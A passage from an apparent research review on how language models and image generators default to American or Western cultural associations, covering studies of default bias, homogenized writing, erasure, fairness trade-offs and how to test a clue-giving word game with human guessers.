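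Arif and colleagues also recorded each model's internal state, the vector that represents the prompt just before the model starts to answer. They did this for each scenario with and without the country. If h₀ is the state without a country and h₁ the state with one, then

shift = |h₁ − h₀| ÷ |h₀|

A shift of zero would mean that naming the country changed nothing at this point, as if that country were already the model's default. In all three models, the United States had the smallest average shift of the 75 countries. Its shift was 52% of the average for the non-Anglophone countries in Llama, 54% in Gemma and 73% in Qwen. Canada and Britain had two of the four smallest shifts in every model, but New Zealand's was the 31st smallest in Gemma.

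A small shift could mean only that a very common country name carries little information, so the researchers checked whether the shift predicts how much the model's advice improves. Naming the country improved advice more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations remained between 0.40 and 0.59 without the Anglophone countries. This supports the idea that the default lies near the United States, though a correlation cannot prove that the shift causes the improvement. The default also differs from the American state, since naming the United States moved it at least half as far as naming a typical non-Anglophone country.

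In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity in small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that distinguish statements about 22 countries. They then gave the models creative-writing prompts that named no country and checked which country's pattern each reply most resembled. The United States was the closest match for 33.1% of replies and Britain for 26.9%.

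Those shares depend on which countries are on the list. It has seven English-speaking entries because it lists England and Scotland separately from the United Kingdom. It has no country in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, so the method would have to match a reply that suited Brazil or Nigeria to another country.

### The model's Americans and real Americans

The default may resemble a model's portrayal of Americans more than actual Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares the two using survey answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating and kissing, would be in each of ten situations, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

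Four leading models of 2025 and early 2026, since superseded, estimated the average rating that people in each society would give to 150 scenarios. They also rated the scenarios with no society named. Each distance in the table is the average difference between two sets of ratings from the same model, in points on the survey's scale. The last column shows how much each model's estimates varied between societies, as a share of the variation in the survey.

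| Model | Default to its ratings for the US | Default to its average for all 90 societies | Variation between societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 | 0.23 | 47% |

The American ratings were the closest of the 90 to the default in three models. In Claude they came second, just behind the Australian ones at 0.16. The Canadian, New Zealand and British ratings were also among the closest.

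The researchers then ranked the 90 societies again, this time by how close their actual survey answers were to each model's default. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The survey relied on volunteers, most of them students, so the American answers may not represent the country well. Still, the result shows a risk in comparing only model output, because Americans might not understand a default clue even if it matches the clue a model gives for Americans. Checking whether they understand it requires human data, such as the association norms that Dai and colleagues used, or actual guessers.

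Going by the last column of the table, if two societies were a full point apart in the survey, a model's estimates would typically put them less than half a point apart. The models were also poor at telling which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The correlation between estimates and survey answers across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33.

This seems to conflict with the clay pots and the traditional dress, where naming a country changed the text a great deal. One explanation is that models have learned a few famous differences well and many ordinary ones badly. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The researchers suggest that people write more about cultural differences that involve vulgarity, although they compared only 15 behaviours. Few people write about "stack" suggesting "queue" in India,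 so models may also learn differences in everyday word associations badly.

### Snow in nearly every Finnish scene

Many image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before drawing the image, usually without showing the new version. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) compared these rewritten prompts in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday scenes in English, such as "a living room", and made 31 more versions of each that named a place and used one of its languages. The Italian version, for example, was a request in Italian for a living room in Italy. Including the originals, this gave 8,960 prompts.

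The researchers again used 1 minus cosine similarity, this time to measure how far each rewritten prompt was from the rewritten default for the same scene. They called the average distance for each place its markedness. The United States was the least marked in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3.

The default prompt was in English, so most of the other versions differed from it in language as well as place. The language difference cannot explain the whole ranking, because Germany came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were also in English. High markedness is not a fault in itself, as Urman and colleagues point out, since a living room in Finland should look different from one in Texas.

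Adding local detail becomes a fault when the system adds the same few details to every scene. Researchers measured this by finding the ten most distinctive words that each system added for each place. For Swiss and Nordic prompts, at least one of the ten appeared in 77% to 96% of scenes. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" turned up whatever the topic, and scenes for Finland had winter scenery even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. Scenes for Egypt had pyramids and hieroglyphs, and scenes for Mexico had sombreros and cacti.

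Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest, and therefore worst, scores on a measure that combines how widely such words spread with how much of the added vocabulary they make up. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest. By this measure, the problem is at least as serious for some of the richest countries in Europe as for the non-Western and non-Anglophone places that the paper's abstract says the systems flatten.

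To check that the rewriting affects the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image generators that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the pictures for Australia only after rewriting, as did cobblestones and pubs for Britain. India was a partial exception because the generators produced bindis and curry even from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The test covered four English-speaking places, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland.

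A clue has to fit its target, which leaves less room for irrelevant details such as snow. But an app that gives its clue-giving model a player's location without showing the player works in a similar way to these image systems. When several clues would fit, the model may choose the one most stereotypical of that place.

### How much naming a country helps

Cultural prompting usually moves a model closer to the named country's values, but how much varies widely between models and countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey about values. The answers yield six scores, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the six differences between their scores.

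With no culture named, five of the eight models were closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, which is further evidence that a default need not be Western. The researchers then told each model to answer as someone from each of the six countries. The total distance to those countries fell for seven models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 points to 792, or about 24%. Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries.

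When prompted to be French, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France, and on the whole they were further from France than with no prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from France and only 60 from the United States. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that America dominates how the models represent the West. If the same is true of word associations, a model told that its guesser is French might still give an American clue.

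Naming a country does little to bring a model's answers closer to that country's if they are already close when no country is named. In a test on survey values, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming the United States brought GPT-OSS 120B only 0.142 units closer to American answers, while naming Jordan brought it 4.289 units closer to Jordanian ones. The internal shifts in CultureLens follow a similar pattern.

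Naming the country also tends to have more effect than switching languages. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scored the values that pictures from six image systems convey. Replacing the United States with China in an English prompt raised the average power distance score by 0.31 and lowered the average individualism score by 0.22. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. The systems still conveyed broadly similar values whichever country the prompt named.

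A model may also have local knowledge that a country name does not bring out. Khanuja and colleagues added a country's pattern of activity directly to a model's internal state, a technique called steering, and compared the output with that of an ordinary prompt that said "I am from" followed by the country. For Gemma 2 9B, two judge models rated the steered text truer to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less true in 24%. They rated its cultural references rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. So the model had more to draw on than the standard symbols. However, rarer references do not always make better clues, because the guesser has to know them too. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

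Another option is to put the cultural information in the prompt. In CultureLens, when the prompt stated both the country and the correct custom, 93% to 96% of written advice matched that custom. But the models followed false information almost as readily. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, only 16% to 43% of answers matched the real one, fewer than with no information at all. When the prompt attributed the false claim to a guide to local customs, the figure fell to between 5% and 7.5%. When the user expressed doubt, it rose to between 43% and 91%. Anyone who gives a clue giver notes on what Indian players associate with a word therefore needs to check the notes first.

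All these methods assume that the prompt's author knows where the guesser comes from. For readers of unknown background, Tan and colleagues had a model answer each question as five cultural characters, who then read each other's answers, looked for points of agreement and revised their own. A final step merged the results into one reply. On English questions, the share of GPT-4o's answers that a panel of AI judges called unbiased rose from 69% to 86%. The panel may have overcounted unbiased answers, since the judges also played cultural characters and ties counted as "no bias". The merged answers can also include items from several cultures, such as mansaf from Jordan and ugali from East Africa in a reply about food, whereas a clue giver limited to one word would have to find a single link that works for all five characters.

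## Who is disadvantaged by a Western default

A tool that suggests words as people write can introduce a Western default into their descriptions of their own food and festivals. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, which they could accept. The others wrote without help.

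The instructions to GPT-4o gave the topic but no country. For Indian writers, it always suggested pizza or sushi first as the food and Christmas first as the festival. The first celebrity it suggested was Western in all but one case, and was never the person the writer chose.

### Speed and effort

The suggestions saved time for both groups. Indians took an average of 278 seconds per text without them and 180 with them, about 35% less. Americans took 232 seconds without them and 161 with them, about 30% less. The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from Indians saving 85 seconds more than Americans to Indians saving 30 seconds less.

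The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, based on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions. Indians scored lower on it partly because they accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task, while Americans accepted 19%. If two people both write 0.4 words a second, one who accepts two suggestions scores 0.2 and one who accepts four scores 0.1. The measure also uses a person's total speed instead of the increase from suggestions, so it can't show how much each suggestion helped.

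Correcting suggestions would be a better sign of extra work. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same tasks, and with enough resamples almost any difference looks significant. With only 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, chance could easily produce even a six-point gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the tool gave Indians worse service.

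### Changes in what Indians wrote

The evidence that suggestions changed people's writing is stronger. The researchers turned each text into a vector and compared Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country.

The researchers measured how far each group's writing moved towards the other's by comparing texts from one country written with suggestions to texts from the other written without them. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American ones, and American texts 0.12 closer to unaided Indian ones. Both shifts are small. The model's text made up 53% of Indians' writing and 42% of Americans', so Indian texts might have moved further even if the suggestions had suited both groups equally. The researchers consider Indians'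 heavier use part of the finding, because people in different countries rely on AI to different degrees.

A simple program could tell Indian from American texts 90.6% of the time when people wrote without the model's suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. These emails hardly mention dishes or festivals, so missing local references can't explain the drop. The model often suggested stock phrases such as "finds you well", and if both groups accept them, their emails become harder to tell apart without becoming more American.

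Some of the changes are visible in the texts. One participant, writing without suggestions, described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi and light the house with earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". One participant writing about biryani without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and lemon pickle, while another, with suggestions, praised its "rich flavors". These examples come from different people, so they don't show what any one of them would otherwise have written.

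Indian participants chose similar subjects with and without suggestions. Three of the 24 who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who had them. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

### Worse service

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts the harms of software into five types, two of which fit a Western default well. Quality-of-service harm arises when a product works less well for people unlike the user its designers imagined. Representational harm arises when a product reflects unjust beliefs about social groups. Other researchers worry that language models are making text more alike everywhere. The table gives examples of each problem, most of them hypothetical.

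| Product | Worse service | Poor or absent representation | Growing sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | "Stack" leads an Indian player to "queue" instead of "pancake" | The clue for "wedding" is always "white" and never "red" | Players everywhere get the same few clues |
| Vocabulary exercise | The program marks "firework" wrong as a match for "cracker" | Example sentences mention only American food | Learners in many countries pick up the same associations |
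| Writing aid | A writer has to replace "Christmas" with "Diwali" | Diwali becomes a generic family party | Emails from Delhi and Ohio read alike |

These problems can occur separately, as when "white" works for Indian players but leaves their own weddings out.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides quality-of-service harm into alienation, extra work and loss of the product's benefit. A player who keeps getting obscure American clues could experience all three. Losing a game is a minor harm, but it is more serious if a vocabulary exercise counts towards a grade or a job application. The *Playbook* calls this kind of harm allocative, because the program's mistake affects who gets an opportunity.

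Chatbots can also give worse answers when they guess where a user lives. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions whose answers depend on location, such as which mobile carriers are reliable. Only 8 to 11% of the answers suited the user's country when the models had no information about the user, compared with over 99% when the prompt gave the location.

A model that isn't told the user's country will inevitably score low, and the exact score depends on which countries are in the test. The score is less revealing than the answers themselves, most of which assumed that the user was in the United States or another Western country. A clarifying question or a note that the answer varies by country would have avoided this assumption.

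A wrong cultural assumption is harder to notice in a word game than in a factual answer. Someone in Bengaluru who gets a list of American phone companies will notice the mistake at once, but a player who misses the link between "stack" and "pancake" may think they guessed badly.

No published experiment appears to have directly measured harm from one-word clues. White and colleagues used programs as the guessers, so their results can't show whether people lost more often, enjoyed the game less or felt left out.

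### Cultural erasure

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of cultural erasure from media studies. It distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where it appears only as a one-dimensional image.

Researchers studying omission told PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, about an interest such as art, history or museums and asked which city to visit. In 280 answers, it never named a city in West, East or Central Africa, in Central Asia or in the Caribbean. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of answers and Western European ones in 41%. But East Asian cities also appeared in 41%, while Eastern European cities appeared in 8% and those in Australia and New Zealand in 3%, so the results don't split simply between Western and non-Western regions. The only Northern European city the model recommended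 was London.

Some regions appeared only in a narrow role. South Asian cities came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and Varanasi made up 68% of the mentions. The researchers also had an older model, PaLM, describe 50 cities, and asked annotators to mark the themes in each description. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to mention the economy than those of cities on any other continent, and less likely to mention culture than those of cities in Europe and the Americas. Both models are long out of date, so these results may not apply to current ones.

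Any answer that recommends one city leaves out thousands of others, so an omission alone does not prove erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as erasing something if a better alternative would emphasize it more and do less to repeat an undesirable pattern, such as a history of ignoring a group. Whoever claims erasure must identify that alternative and say what knowledge the text should reflect. For example, a translation does not erase a fact that was missing from the original.

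Using "white" once as a clue for "wedding" is hardly erasure, since a single word has to leave almost everything out. But if a game gives "white" in a thousand rounds and never gives "red", a version that sometimes used "red" would be a clear alternative. Researchers can count how often each clue appears, but deciding whether the absence of "red" is unjust requires a value judgement. Liu and colleagues say that every finding of erasure involves one.

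Such counts are still rare. *Position* (2026) lists cultural erasure as an open problem and notes that the field has no systematic way to measure which cultures models are most likely to erase or distort.

### Growing sameness

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that widespread use of the same models could reduce variety in how people write, reason and see the world. It also notes that developers increasingly train new models on text from existing ones, which could compound the loss.

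Westerners can lose their usual style too. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar signs of indirectness per 100 words, and measured how far each AI-assisted email differed from the person's unaided one.

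| Average shift, in markers per 100 words | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| Americans | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft clashed with their usual style, largely because people edited the draft so little. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the average final email came from the draft.

The shifts would probably be smaller in everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for maximum contrast. The models were also more indirect when prompted in Japanese (10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 in English), so an ordinary draft would suit Japanese users better than the direct one in the experiment.

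Knowing how much a default changes people's writing is not enough to tell who is worse off, because shifts of the same size can have different consequences. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an overly blunt email to a superior is a real social risk in Japan, while excessive politeness does an American little harm.

Dhingra argues that the value of sameness depends on the task, since people want consistent answers to factual questions but variety in brainstorming and in portrayals of social groups. A vocabulary exercise involves both, because learners in every country need the same definition of "festival" but the example sentence doesn't have to be about Christmas for all of them.

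### Two clues and several ideas of fairness

Suppose a clue giver has to choose between two clues for the same target without knowing who the guesser is. Clue A works for 95% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. Clue B works for 75% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. If p is group 1's share of the players, the average success rates in percent are

A: 95p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 65p

B: 75p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 5p

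Clue A has the higher average only if 60p is more than 40, so group 1 must make up more than two thirds of the players.

| Group 1's share of players | Average for clue A | Average for clue B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Two thirds | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 74.0% |

A rule that protects the worse-served group always chooses B, because 70% is better than 30% however many players belong to each group.

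Both rules can lead to results that are hard to defend. With 80% of players in group 1, A has the higher average, even though it fails for most of the other 20%. But if A worked for 69% of group 2, protecting the worse-served group would still mean choosing B, which would lower the success rate in group 1 by 20 percentage points to raise it in group 2 by one. Choosing the clue with the smallest gap between groups has a similar problem, since it would select a clue that works for only 40% of each group over B.

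*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) connects the protective rule to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group does. The paper acknowledges that critics find the principle too averse to risk. One alternative is to keep the average but give more weight to improvements in low success rates than to improvements in high ones. Averaging the square roots of the success rates does this, and clue A then scores higher only if group 1 makes up more than 73% of players.

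Researchers can measure the success rates in experiments, and a company can count its players, but choosing between these rules is a value judgement that data can't settle.

The choice of clue can also change who plays. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that people are more likely to leave if it works badly for them. Suppose that 100 players from each group join every month, and that the share who stay each month equals the clue's success rate. The size of each group then settles at

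100 ÷ (1 − success rate)

Clue A gives 2,000 players from group 1 and 143 from group 2, so group 1 makes up 93%. Clue B gives 400 and 333, so group 1 makes up 55%. Whichever clue a company started with, it would find that the average favours that clue. Real players are unlikely to leave so readily, but even a weaker effect would make the current mix of players a poor guide to who might have enjoyed the game.

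Hashimoto and colleagues tested this idea with text autocompletion. They had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets written in African-American or standard American English and say whether they would keep using the tool. They used the answers to simulate how the number of users would change. Training that protected the worst-served users raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly in the standard American English group. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and the departures were only simulated.

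### Objections

If the goal is success on average, a default should suit most users, which is a good argument for American associations in a game played mostly by Americans. But the model's default does not depend on who plays the game. Without further instructions, it would produce the same American associations in a game sold in Kerala, where the argument would favour Indian ones.

No clue is free of culture, since even "galaxy" for "space" depends on knowing English and some astronomy. But a clue doesn't have to be perfectly neutral to improve on "stack". It only has to help Indian players without disadvantaging American players too much. The lack of neutral clues is a stronger objection to using generic clues all the time. Such a game could work equally well in every country without ever mentioning anyone's food, films or festivals, but players who enjoy local references would miss them,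 and the clues would become more alike.

Users can also state their country, which in *LUCid* solved almost all of the problem for questions about location. Comparisons of text written for named countries show that this is less reliable for word choice. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) describes a later writing experiment with Indian participants that included Sarvam-M, an Indian model. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, an American custom for the Fourth of July. Telling the model that its user was Indian produced more Indian references but did not remove the deeper bias in its suggestions.

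Stating a country is also extra work that only people outside the default have to do. Agarwal and colleagues point out that writing aids built into other software often give users no way to instruct the model. Users also cannot count on a chatbot to use what they revealed in earlier conversations. Okite and colleagues gave models the user's side of 50 earlier conversations, which contained indirect hints about facts such as the user's age, health or location. The share of suitable answers rose only from 43–47% to 49–57%. Stating the user's country directly would probably have helped more.

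Tailoring output to a group can stereotype its members. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations when users revealed their identity, deliberately or through indirect cues. The chatbots did not disclose that identity had influenced the recommendations. The study covered four American racial groups, so it does not show how often this happens with nationality.

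This is a good reason to avoid guessing a player's background from a name or location, but a weaker objection to letting players choose the kind of clues they want or to learning from their guesses. But Sakai and colleagues note that automatic adaptation can make wrong inferences and may come across as mimicry, while settings create more work for users.

If a program gives clue A to group 1 and clue B to group 2 but misidentifies 10% of each group, the success rate is 93% for group 1 and 66% for group 2. Compared with giving everybody clue B, group 1 gains 18 percentage points and group 2 loses four. That loss falls entirely on the people in group 2 whom the program mistakes for members of group 1, whose chance of success drops from 70% to 30%.

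## How to test a clue generator for cultural bias

To find out whether a clue generator works as well in India as in the United States, a developer needs people in both countries to play the game. Cheaper methods can help explain why clues fail, but they can't show that the clues fail.

| Method | What it observes | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association norms, with a score such as position-weighted recall | Whether the model's likeliest words match people's responses in each country | Human norms that record country; probabilities or many repeated answers | Is the default skewed? |
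| Filling a blank, with a score such as the Cultural Bias Score | Whether local or Western names have a higher probability | Lists of local and Western entities; probabilities | Is the default skewed? |
| Text with and without a named country | Which country's version is most like the default | Matching prompts; a measure of similarity | Is the default skewed? |
| Guessing games with the model as guesser | Whether the model can identify local people, places and foods from hints | Entity lists; a judge that knows the answers | Is knowledge missing? |
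| Human guessers | Whether people in each region pick the target | Guessers from every region; boards and clues | Do clues fail with real players? |

Testers cannot see the probabilities in many commercial models, so they have to request the same clue many times and count the answers. Models often recognise a local answer that they would not write themselves, so having them choose from a list of clues, though easier, would not reliably show what they write. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked eight models about the customs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but a linguist rated only 2.3% of its free-text answers fully correct.

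### Clues for human guessers

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested model-written clues on people, but only in Italian and without comparing regions. They used Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target without using the forbidden words on the card. Two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote descriptions of up to 30 words. To keep the models from using forbidden words, the researchers told them not to in the prompt, blocked the words during writing or, for Gemma only, steered its internal activity away from them. Eight people then guessed the targets on 80 cards, with two people guessing each card from different descriptions.

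People identified the target from 30.8% of the descriptions. The rate was 38.1% with blocking, 31.0% with steering and 23.4% with the prompt alone. These percentages are consistent with 63, 29 and 64 guesses, respectively. With so few guesses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between blocking and the prompt alone runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

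The annotators also described cards for each other. They found the target from 85% of the carefully written descriptions and 95% of the spontaneous ones. These cards differed from the ones the models described, but the gap between human and model results is far too large for that to explain it. Human clues are worth adding to any such test because they show what success rate is achievable. Without them, a developer whose clues work for 60% of Indian guessers can't tell whether the clues are poor or the targets are hard.

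A clue can fail for reasons other than cultural bias. One clue for semolina described a small, hard bump on the skin, which would mislead guessers anywhere. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate in similar ways.

Models were poor substitutes for human guessers. On ten words that everybody described, the target was among Gemma's ten most likely answers for 30% of the human descriptions, and among gpt-oss's for about 1%. Neither model ranked the target first for any description. This may be partly due to the scoring, which checked only the first token of the answer and so would have counted an answer that began with an article such as "the" as a miss.

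### A test in five steps

A comparison of regions can follow the same design with a few additions.

1. **Choose the targets.** People from each region suggest words, and others in every region confirm that they know them. The tester records who suggested each word and puts the targets on fixed boards.
2. **Generate the clues.** The tester requests a clue for each target with no region named, then with each region named, and changes nothing else in the prompt. Each request runs perhaps 50 times, at the same settings as the real game. The tester counts the answers, then draws one at random for the guessers, so that they see common and rare clues about as often as players would.
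3. **Label the clues.** Raters from several regions mark whose knowledge each clue needs, without knowing which prompt produced it. One of the options has to be "no particular region".
4. **Have people play.** Guessers from each region see the same boards and clues, and each person sees a target only once. Some of the clues need no local knowledge, and people from each region have written some of the others.
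5. **Compare the success rates.** The tester subtracts one region's rate from another's, corrects for the gap on neutral clues, and reports a confidence interval.

*JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors in model-written text, offers a useful standard for recruiting people to label the clues. Its annotators had spent at least half their lives in the country they judged. Uzor and colleagues suggest finer labels. They looked for Western defaults, but also for answers that described Africa in general or another ethnic group's customs. A clue for an Igbo guesser can fail in any of these ways, and a choice between "Western" and "local" would miss the last two.

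### A worked example with invented data

Suppose a company tests its game with 80 targets, using 60 guessers in the United States and 60 in India. Every guesser sees all 80 boards, 20 with each kind of clue in the table. That gives 1,200 guesses per country for each kind of clue.

| Clues (invented figures) | United States | India | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| No country named | 80% | 66% | 14 |
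| United States named | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| India named | 71% | 78% | −7 |

Subtracting the 4-point gap on neutral clues from the default's 14-point gap leaves 10 points as the cultural part. To estimate the uncertainty, the company draws random sets of players and targets from its data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the figure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results run from 4 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true figure could be well below 10.

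Naming India in the prompt raises success among Indians from 66% to 78%, which suggests that the model's default clues are skewed. If the rate had stayed at 66%, the model might have lacked local knowledge, and a guessing game about Indian people and foods could help to check that. The Indian clues lower success among Americans from 80% to 71%, so they are not a solution for everyone.

Raters label 16 of the 80 default clues as American. The average gap is 50 points for those clues and 5 for the other 64, which gives the overall gap of 14. The company could remove most of the gap by replacing those 16, a fifth of the total.

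It could not reliably measure the gap between countries for any single clue, however, because only 15 people per country saw each one. At success rates of 80% and 66%, the margin of error on the 14-point gap would be about 31 points either way.

### How many guesses the test needs

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for the number of observations each group needs. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, it becomes

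n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 80% from 70%, the test needs

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290 guesses per group

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 293. Smaller gaps need far more guesses. Distinguishing 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 guesses per group, while distinguishing 80% from 60% takes about 78.

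These numbers hold only if the guesses are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person who saw a different target. But the same players and words appear many times. Ten people missing the same obscure clue is weaker evidence about the clue generator than ten people missing ten different clues. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which allowing for repeated items more than tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. The number of guesses needed grows with the square of the standard error, so tripling the error would raise the requirement from 290 guesses to about 2,600.

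When every player sees every target, the squared standard error of the gap between two regions is roughly

g²/W + 2s²/P + 0.37/(W × P)

where W is the number of targets and P the number of players in each region. The letter g stands for how much the gap varies between targets, and s for how much skill varies between players, both as standard deviations. The 0.37 is the sum of 0.16 and 0.21 from the earlier calculation. To detect a 10-point gap as reliably as before, the total has to be no more than (0.10 ÷ 2.8)², or about 0.00128.

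Suppose g is 20 points and s is 10. The table shows the approximate number of players needed.

| Targets | Players per region | Guesses per region |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | no number is enough | – |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 30 | 2,400 |

With 30 targets, the first term alone is 0.04 ÷ 30, or 0.00133, which is over the limit. More players can't reduce it, because they only give a more precise result for the same 30 words. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes the same problem in psychology experiments and recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. That figure is for reaction times and does not apply directly to guesses.

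The limit applies only if the company wants to draw conclusions about words outside the test. If the game will only ever use those 30 boards, g no longer matters and adding more players does help.

A small pilot can supply realistic values for g and s. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* explains how to use free software to simulate a planned experiment in which the same people and items recur.

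### Sensitivity to wording and format

A model may give different clues if the tester changes a detail of the prompt that should not matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or the full text. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the standard deviation across 15 countries).

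The models also rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly changed the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions. Asking the model to explain its rating changed the ratings on three dimensions, and varying its role between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant also changed them on three. Ratings may have good reason to differ by role, though, since an employer and an applicant could reasonably prefer different letters.

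An answer format can create a preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. Raters who have to call every clue either Western or local could produce a similar false pattern, so the third step includes "no particular region".

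Telling the models to answer as a typical person from a given country did not make their answers resemble those of people there. The average distance between a model's answers and human ones was 6.14 times the distance between the human answers of different countries, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. Part of this gap is expected because national averages differ less from each other than individual answers do. But the gap is another reason to test clues for a named country on people who live there.

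These experiments covered opinions and hiring, so they do not show how stable clues are. A tester can measure this by writing about five versions of the request in advance, using them all, and reporting the gap for each. If the gap is 14 points with one version and 2 with another, the 14-point gap reflects the wording more than the model. The tester should also vary the order of the words on the board. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled the options in their multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models.

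Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plan before the experiment, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They further recommend having someone try to overturn the finding by making small changes to the method.

### Separating language from culture

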